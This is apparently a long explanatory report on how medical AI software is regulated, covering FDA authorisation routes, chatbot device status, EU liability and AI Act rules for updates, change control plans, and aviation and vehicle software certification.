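American law defines a device in a similar way, as an article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators use the term "software as a medical device" for a program that meets this definition without being part of any hardware. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into classes I, II and III. A manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission before selling a device that carries more than low risk, and there are three main routes to getting it.

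- In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety.
- The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The manufacturer has no predicate, so it must show independently that the device is safe and effective. Later devices can then use it as their predicate.
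- Premarket approval is for class III devices and requires the most evidence, usually including clinical trials.

In 2020 the FDA moved software that marks suspected lung nodules on X-rays from class III to class II. A program that might be class III in Europe can therefore reach American hospitals through a 510(k). The manufacturer could name version 1, the hand-written rule, as the predicate for version 2, the neural network, if tests showed that version 2 finds tumours at least as well. The FDA can also approve a plan for later changes in the same review.

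Each 510(k) depends on an earlier decision, which may itself have depended on another. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in evidence can pass down this chain. A manufacturer can even use a predicate that another company has voluntarily recalled, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

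Version 3 would be harder to place because it sends scans to a general-purpose model. If that model is generative, meaning it composes text or images, the company would struggle to find a predicate. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative device. The FDA has given breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with reviewers, to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that would interpret chest X-rays and draft reports.

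### Decision support and wellness products

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
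4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the program.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the criteria, and the scan program fails the first. All three versions therefore remain devices, however clearly they explain their marks.

For software that reads only records, using AI can affect whether the software meets the fourth criterion. Suppose a program estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. If it adds points for smoking and high blood pressure, a doctor can check the sum. A neural network using the same facts may give only a percentage, so its maker has to find another way to let the doctor judge the result. The exemption doesn't mention machine learning, but makers of opaque software have more trouble qualifying for it.

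In January 2026, the FDA revised how it interprets these criteria. Under the old guidance, software had to offer a professional more than one option. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the agency will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* adds that such software is still technically a device. The FDA has said only that it does not intend to enforce the rules if the software meets the other criteria, and a later administration could reverse that policy.

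Small differences in purpose can still change whether software counts as a device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* cites an FDA example in which software that predicts long-term heart risk from established data can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent heart attack is a device. The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA confirms that its device policies still apply to software meant for patients and caregivers.

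On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products, which are meant for staying healthy rather than managing an illness. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) says the agency will not focus on wellness products that measure values such as blood glucose. A watch that shows blood pressure may therefore avoid review if it is sold for fitness, but would need review if it is sold for detecting hypertension. A day later, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

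### How much testing authorised devices have had

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counts 1,553 authorized through a 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete.

Windecker and colleagues read the public summaries of all 903 devices listed by August 2024, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 56%. The summaries stated that no such study had been done for 218 devices and were unclear about the other 180. Of the reported studies, only 41 were identified as prospective without random assignment and 12 as randomised. Another 193 used previously collected data, and the summaries did not give the design of the remaining 259. Fewer than a third of the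 studies gave results by sex.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence and found far less of it. Of 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025, they could link 34 to a registered trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival or disability. The trial count is probably too low, because they found trials through identification numbers on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any that a company left out. Accuracy can also be a sensible first measure for a program that only marks scans, but finding more tumours may not help anyone live longer if many of the extra ones would never have grown.

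### What recalls can show

A recall can be anything from a software correction to removing a product from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

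The study, published in JAMA Health Forum, also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Large companies may also sell more units and have better systems for noticing faults.

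A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Before adjustment for other differences, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After statistical adjustment, devices whose summaries did not say whether a study existed had a risk of recall at any given time 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

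Hardware may explain part of this. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for that difference, so some of their recalls may reflect problems with pumps and scanners rather than with AI. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a problem, so a program that misses tumours won't be recalled if the hospital using it never checks its results.

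Of the 43 recalled devices in the newer study, 12 had problems with how people used them, including uses the manufacturer had not expected. This was the most common type of problem. Even when a manufacturer states an intended purpose precisely, people on a ward may use the device for something else.

### A chatbot that nobody sells for diagnosis

The intended purpose test is hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Many people describe their symptoms to these chatbots and ask what is wrong, even though the developers say they are not for diagnosis.

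In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (npj Digital Medicine, March 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested GPT-4 and Llama-3. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that they played a clinician who enters a case and asks for more advice as it develops. They gave the models examples of answers that would keep software outside the FDA's definition of a device, and repeated every combination of inputs five times because the answers vary.

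Both models still gave device-like advice across a broad range of cases, most often in emergencies. The FDA assumes in its guidance that a clinician has no time to review a recommendation in an emergency, so emergency advice falls outside the exemption. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling emergency services, which any bystander could do. They also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing a tube in a vein, which takes training.

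The experiment used written cases and two models that are now old, and newer models may follow such instructions more closely. It also measured only whether the chatbot's output resembled a device's, while whether the chatbot is a device depends on intent. Still, the study undermines the idea that a developer can keep a chatbot outside device law just by instructing it not to produce device-like output.

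Martin and Peile's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) argues that ChatGPT Health already falls within the definition of a medical device. OpenAI launched the chatbot in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, and users can upload their health records to it. OpenAI's announcement describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile reply that the FDA may infer intent from any relevant source, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. In their view, a company has chosen diagnosis as a use if it knows people will ask for diagnoses and builds no barrier to prevent this.

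If that argument depends on missing barriers alone, it would also apply to a search engine, which has none either. The FDA has also been cautious about inferring intent from use. Under a rule it amended in 2021, a company's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device for something else does not by itself prove that the company intends that use. The rule doesn't protect a product that has never been authorised, but a court might find the reasoning persuasive. The uploaded records are better evidence of intent, since a tool that interprets one person's blood tests is much closer to medicine than an encyclopedia is.

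The same argument would be harder to make in Europe, where the definition of intended purpose refers to the manufacturer's own materials. A disclaimer would still fail if the advertising contradicted it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that people increasingly use general models for health decisions despite the disclaimers, and that existing models probably don't meet the requirements for medical devices.

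### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no rules. It sets out a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, from only informing, through directing or taking action under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

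The FDA is also considering whether to examine generative devices somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks for knowledge and safety, and then on real patients' data or by running silently alongside clinicians. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers this essentially the testing that device makers already do, under new names. In her view, the harder problem is that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how a maker should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

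Another idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this arrangement before but has been reluctant to carry it out. The TEMPO pilot programme already lets some companies collect data from patients without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

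For version 3, the company that sells the scan program would have to evaluate the finished device, including the model inside it. The model's developer could file confidential information with the FDA for the seller to cite, but this would help only if the developer chose to do so and kept the file up to date.

None of this settles whether a general chatbot is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that FDA's paper does not clarify this threshold issue, and warns that formal policy could take months or years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks the agency to exclude software functions that do not meet the statutory definition of a device. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he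 wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

### How well intended purpose suits AI

The case for regulating medical AI as device software is strong where a product has one purpose. Its class depends on the harm an error could do, so a hospital would not need to settle whether logistic regression counts as AI, as a bank might. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence and monitor the product after sale, which is useful because software may perform worse on a new scanner. The weak evidence behind many American devices is a fair criticism of the 510(k) route but a poor reason to abandon the framework, because the FDA could demand better studies without changing the definition of a device.

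*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes a deeper problem with general-purpose models, whose broad abilities conflict with the MDR's approach to risk management. A manufacturer normally starts with a defined use and lists what could go wrong, but the seller of version 3 starts with a model that can do thousands of things and has to work back to the use it intends.

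The other objection is that a maker can avoid regulation by choosing how it describes its product. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administration. Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said that its personalised wellness advice needed no premarket submission. Such choices are often legitimate, since a tool that books appointments should not need a clinical trial.

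Avoiding the MDR also loses a company sales when customers choose a product for its claimed purpose. If the company behind the scan program called it an image viewer, hospitals looking for a tumour detector would buy something else. A chatbot's developer loses much less, because people already know that the chatbot will answer medical questions and will use it for them without any advertising. After an injury, a disclaimer of medical use protects the developer less than it does under the MDR, because under the 2024 Directive a court also considers reasonably foreseeable use.

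Weissman suggests several ways to close the gap. Developers could restrict a model's answers to its authorised use, as they already do for dangerous information, though he says it is very hard to keep a model to one topic. Regulators could set separate rules for clinicians and bystanders, who need different advice. They could also create an authorisation for general decision support that isn't tied to a particular disease. Weissman expects this to be easier than restricting the model's answers, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

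## Change after approval: updates, continued learning and the point at which a product becomes new

Product law developed around goods that were finished when they left the factory. A kettle maker had little influence over a kettle after it was sold, so courts could sensibly judge its safety as of the day it left the factory. Under the 1985 Directive, a producer could escape liability by proving that the defect had probably arisen after the producer put the product into circulation. Software companies keep changing programs after selling them, so the law must define when a changed program becomes a new product.

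Three updates to the scan program show how the rules differ:

- A bug fix. On images from one brand of scanner, version 2 draws its marks two centimetres too low. The developers correct the drawing code and leave the network alone.
- Retraining. The company trains version 2 further on scans from ten more hospitals, which changes its weights.
- A new model. The developer of the general-purpose model under version 3 withdraws it, and the seller switches to its successor.

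### Liability while the manufacturer keeps control

The European Union's 2024 Directive ties liability for later defects to the "manufacturer's control" rather than to the date of sale. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control over an update, a modification or an added component if it makes the change itself or consents to someone else making it. It also has control for as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does.

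The manufacturer can still argue that the defect arose after the sale, but Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. If any of the three updates makes the scan program miss tumours it used to find, the patient can sue the manufacturer as if the defect had been there from the start.

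This includes the seller of version 3, even though another company changes the model. A seller that builds its product on a model it knows the developer will update has arguably consented to the updates. Under recital 18, merely making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand is not consent. A company whose image viewer lets hospitals plug in any model they like would therefore have a stronger case that it did not consent.

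Control also affects which date a court uses to judge a product's safety. Article 7 refers to the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, so a court may hold a program sold in 2027 to the safety that people expect in 2030 if the manufacturer controlled it until then.

The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by failing to supply one. Suppose criminals discover how to make the scan program hide its marks, and the manufacturer issues no patch. Under recital 51, it can't defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the attack when it sold the program. If it issues a patch and the hospital doesn't install it, the manufacturer may keep its defence, because installation is outside its control.

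Recital 51 mentions only security, but Article 11(2) refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety". Suppose hospitals buy new scanners and version 2 becomes less accurate on their images. A patient could argue that retraining was a necessary safety update. The company would cite the recital, but the binding text seems to favour the patient. If courts agree with the patient, a company can't avoid liability by leaving its network unchanged.

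### When liability law treats a changed product as new

The original manufacturer is normally liable for its own updates, so the concept of "substantial modification" matters more for others who change a product and for time limits.

Article 4(18) takes the threshold from product safety law where that law has one. The MDR has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's concept, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, so a court may have to use the directive's fallback test for the scan program. Under that test, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

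1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Recital 39 joins similar conditions with "or", which would cover many more changes, but the article takes precedence. The bug fix is not substantial, because it restores the intended performance and lowers the risk. Retraining is substantial if the company had not foreseen it and it makes misses more likely, perhaps for one group of patients. The new model could easily count as substantial if it fails in ways the old one did not, for example by describing spots that aren't there.

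Recital 40 extends the same rules to changes that result from an AI system's continuous learning. The product then counts as new from the time the modification happens. That date would be hard to find, because a network that learned a little from every scan might take several months to change enough to count as new, and copies in different hospitals would reach that point at different times.

If a hospital retrains a company's AI system on its own patients' data without the company's consent and puts the result into service, the hospital may become the manufacturer of a new product. It can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. A garage that rebuilds a car's brakes can use this defence when the airbag fails. Retraining usually alters weights throughout a network, so the hospital may be unable to identify an unaffected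 part.

Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the manufacturer places the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Under recital 58, a substantial modification starts a new period, but a lesser update does not. Suppose the company supplies version 2 in January 2027 and retrains it every year, as planned in its risk assessment. In March 2037, a retraining causes the program to miss a tumour. On a literal reading of the directive, the patient's claim expired in January 2037, two months before the error existed. She could argue that the update is itself software, and therefore a product first supplied in 2037. The directive leaves open whether that argument would succeed.

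A substantial modification might also bring an old program under the new law. If the company sold version 2 in 2025 and substantially modifies it in 2027, the recitals treat the result as a new product made available in 2027. That suggests the 2024 Directive, rather than the 1985 one, would govern the harm it causes.

### Changes that need a new check in the EU

Under the MDR, a manufacturer whose device needed a notified body generally has to go back to that body before making changes that could affect safety or performance. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, explain that an update to an AI device may count as a significant change and lead to a new conformity assessment. They write that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a model that stays fixed.

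Companies have little official guidance on which changes are significant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends drawing on the Medical Device Coordination Group's flowchart and examples for software changes. But that guidance formally covers only devices still sold under certificates from before the MDR. For newer devices, the answer depends mainly on the company's quality system and its notified body. The bug fix would probably stay within the quality system, while the retrained network and the new model would probably need the notified body's approval.

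The AI Act has a separate test in Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, so a system can count as new even if it has not learned since approval.

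Schnurr notes that, under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a company doing a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected. This exemption is less useful for retraining, which can alter the program's answer on any scan.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for AI systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance, had them assessed in the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one could save the provider several later assessments, but the notified body would have to accept more at the start.

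Whether a new general-purpose model counts as a substantial modification also depends on what the first assessment anticipated. The seller of version 3 can't anticipate model changes without the developer's help. Under Article 25(4), as rewritten by the European Union's 2026 amendment, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs to comply with the Act. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The article doesn't mention advance notice of updates, but a careful seller would ask for it.

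### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022 for medical devices, whether or not they use AI.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency issued this final guidance on 4 December 2024, and the FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

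- The description of modifications lists each planned change. For version 2, it might be yearly retraining on chest scans from new hospitals.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The company might have to show that the new network misses no more than 4% of tumours overall, and no more than a set share among people with scarred lungs.
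- The impact assessment weighs benefits and risks. Retraining might improve results on new scanners but worsen them on old ones, so the protocol would need to test both.

The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include retraining on the same kind of data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. All changes must stay within the product's intended use. The agency will also consider updates that the software makes automatically, but prefers them to have clear limits.

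If the retrained network fails its test, the company can't release it under the plan. A company that releases it anyway has departed from the plan, and the FDA can seek an injunction or seize the device. Another manufacturer that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan.

The new model for version 3 is much harder to plan for, because the seller would have to describe a model that doesn't exist yet and that another company will design. The seller could promise to keep using one fixed version of the model until a replacement passes its tests, but only if the developer keeps that version available. The FDA might still find "whatever model comes next" too vague.

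| Update | Does the ten-year limit restart? | MDR: does a notified body have to approve it? | AI Act: new assessment? | FDA: new submission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Retraining | If unforeseen and riskier | Likely | Possibly, unless planned | Likely, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| New general-purpose model | If unforeseen and riskier | Very likely | Likely, unless planned | Very likely |

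### A plan in use

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used images alone. Under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the device, its maker, Imvaria, added a second network of a different design that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the program uses the original network.

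*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from the company, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The old version recognised 34 of the 83 patients who had the disease, and the new one recognised 37. False alarms among the other 217 fell from 29 to 26. These differences are too small to show that the new version is better, but the plan did not require it to be. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device, and the company had to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old version. The new version easily passed that comparison.

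That margin is generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, since a ten-point drop would mean missing almost a quarter of the patients it used to catch. But the company had fixed the margin in advance, so it couldn't choose a convenient one after seeing the results. The case also shows that a plan can cover more than new training data, because Imvaria added a new type of network.

Few manufacturers have such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers had not been identified. Use may be growing, since Carvalho et al. (2025) counted only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024. Some companies may not intend to change their networks.

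### The grace period for AI systems already on sale

The 2026 amendment also clarifies what happens to AI systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules apply (August 2028 for medical devices). Under Article 111(2), the AI Act covers these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which may matter for a program sold to public hospitals.

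According to recital 39, the exemption covers a type and model rather than each copy. If the company lawfully supplies one copy of version 2 in July 2028, it can keep selling that version in 2032 without the AI Act's extra certification, as long as the design is unchanged. If the design changes significantly, the company must comply in full.

Engineers can compare drawings to see whether a machine's design has changed, but it is less clear what counts as a neural network's "design". The term could cover only the architecture and training method, which stay the same when the company retrains the network, or it could also include the weights, which retraining changes. If the weights are excluded, version 2 could behave quite differently in 2032 and keep its exemption. If they are included, ordinary retraining might end the exemption, depending on how much change is "significant". Including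 them fits the purpose of the law better, because the weights determine which tumours the program marks.

In Version 3, the seller may change nothing while the underlying model changes every month. Each update might be minor, yet after three years the program could have little in common with the one sold in 2028. The amendment does not specify whether to compare each update with the previous month's version or with the original.

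The exception for planned changes may not help either. It covers only changes the provider specified in its first assessment under the AI Act, and an exempt system has never had one. A company could protect its exemption by freezing the network, even if retraining would help patients. But under liability law, it may then have to pay for harm that a safety update would have prevented.

### Can planning keep up with learning?

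Supporters of change plans believe they allow existing device law to accommodate learning systems. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that the plans let companies refine algorithms with real-world data without compromising oversight, and that approvals could otherwise become a bottleneck. The American statute supports their case because it works without a legal definition of AI.

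Freyer and colleagues welcome change plans, which the proposed MDR reform would introduce in the EU, but object that they cover only changes a company can anticipate when it applies. Their examples are diagnostic models that keep learning from new data and AI agents that consult changing databases. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* similarly warns that an authorised American plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or "unrestricted model replacement".

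Much of this limit comes from requiring approval before a change, because officials can't assess a change that nobody has described, whether it affects a neural network or a pacemaker's battery. Open-ended learning is also still unusual in medicine. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, describes learning devices on the market as generally locked. A company that unlocked one would need a reliable way to notice when its performance declined. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because it isn't a reportable event.

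Even a planned change can have effects that the company did not foresee. Schnurr imagines a hospital that connects AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system has not changed, but it now receives scores that differ from those its vendor tested it on, and it may react too late when a patient deteriorates. The law leaves unclear whether either vendor or the hospital should have retested the alarms.

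## Evidence of safety: how aviation and vehicle authorities certify software, and what learned behaviour changes

A plan for future updates is useful only if its tests can show that the changed program is safe. Aviation authorities have some of the strictest rules on such evidence, but developed those rules for programs in which a person had chosen every instruction. Vehicle authorities, especially in the United States, rely more on correcting problems after cars are on the road.

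### Ordinary software under DO-178C

Most software in airliners follows DO-178C, a standard that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to meet legal requirements, though the standard itself isn't law.

Engineers first assess what a software failure could do to the aircraft, which determines the software's assurance level. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and level D software 26.

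| Level | Worst result of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Every condition, showing that it matters by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing |

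For levels A to C, developers break the software requirements into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. They must then trace each requirement to code and a test, so that no function is forgotten, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so that the program does nothing its designers didn't ask for.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a requirement calls for an alarm if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either low or has its flaps set for landing. The programmer should write:

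alarm = gear up AND (low OR flaps set)

The programmer mistakenly types AND instead of OR, so the alarm sounds only if all three conditions are true. At level C, one test is enough to run the statement. At level B, a tester could use one case with all three conditions true and another with all three false, and the faulty program would pass both.

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, meaning that the tests must show each condition changing the result by itself. For the correct formula, four tests are enough:

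| Test | Gear up | Low | Flaps set | Alarm expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the height, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. The faulty program stays silent in test 1, which exposes the error.

If tests based on the requirements never run some part of the code, the developers must find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be unnecessary.

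### Which steps still work for a trained network

If a company trains a neural network to find the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft, much of the usual process still applies.

| Step | For the trained network |
|---|---|
| Assessing the danger if the function fails | Works as before |
| Requirements for the whole function | Work, often as limits on error |
| Low-level requirements | No equivalent for individual weights |
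| Tracing | Stops at the network |
| Structural coverage | Easy to reach, but nearly meaningless |
| Testing against requirements | Works, but only for the images tested |
| Version control and problem reports | Work as before |

DO-178C still suits the code that runs the network, which mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Engineers can check that the code does this arithmetic correctly, but they can't check in the same way that the weights are right, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31 rather than 0.29. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by a committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, describes this low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

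Structural coverage fails because a single image can run every statement in the code. Many networks also contain a decision that replaces negative sums with zero, but one image normally produces both positive and negative sums, which covers that decision too. Version 2 of the scan program could therefore reach full coverage on its first scan, whether or not it marked the tumour. Coverage also can't reveal unwanted functions in a network, because most weights contribute to most answers and no separate block of code stands out as unexplained.

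### Why testing cannot replace the missing steps

Enough testing would in principle make tracing unnecessary, but the amount needed is enormous. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a test with no failures, engineers can find the 95% upper bound on the rate by asking which rate would have given such a good result only 5% of the time:

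e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

For large airliners, the usual limit for each type of catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night roughly 340 years. If the company changed the software during that time, it could not simply count the earlier hours. Simulators produce hours faster, but those hours are good evidence only if the simulated world resembles the real one.

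The same arithmetic applies to hand-written software, so DO-178C relies on a record of how people specified, wrote and reviewed a program rather than on proof of its failure rate. Part of that record is missing for a neural network, and no realistic amount of testing can make up for the gap at level A.

### Waymo's miles and the RAND estimate

Testing is closer to sufficient for cars than for airliners, because human drivers set a much lower standard. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated, using the same formula with miles in place of hours, that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the human rate is about one death in 3 million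 hours, around 300 times the limit for one catastrophic failure in an airliner.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost exactly that distance, though this does not mean it has passed RAND's test. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

RAND's figure assumes no deaths. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so ignoring this one because the Waymo was standing still would favour the company. But the national rate counts a death only once, even when several vehicles crash, so counting it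 in full against Waymo would be unfair.

Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly. If ten versions had each driven 27 million miles without a death, the upper bound for any one of them would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Adding the miles together makes sense only if each version is at least as safe as the one before, which is part of what the company has to prove. Waymo's cars have also driven mostly in cities, while the national rate includes country roads at night.

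The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injuries are common enough to measure. RAND put the human rate at 78 per 100 million miles in 2015, which would mean about 210 injuries over the distance Waymo's cars drove. A drop of 82% on that scale is too large to be due to chance, although the result depends on a fair choice of human drivers for comparison. It also doesn't establish the death rate, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

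### What aviation authorities have proposed

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. The developer has to show that the training data are correct and represent the conditions in which the network will operate. The trained network must also perform well on data not used in training and cope with disturbances.

The developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. For the runway finder, these might be daylight, clear air and runways of a certain width. The test images must cover that domain. This is the nearest equivalent to structural coverage, but it is less complete because a list of operating conditions may omit something, such as fresh tar on the runway, while a programmer can list every condition in an alarm formula.

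A network can get perfect results on a large test set and still make many errors in service. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 independently chosen images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3 in 10,000. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network with that error rate would make about 11 errors an hour. Other parts of the system have to catch these errors, for example by comparing successive images or checking the position against satellite navigation.

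EASA therefore said it would at first accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only in components below levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Under these limits, the runway finder could help the pilots, but a safe landing could not depend on it.

EASA also classifies AI by its level of authority. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI can act while a person oversees it, and level 3 AI has full authority with a person at a distance or absent. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that adds level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by rewards) and symbolic AI.

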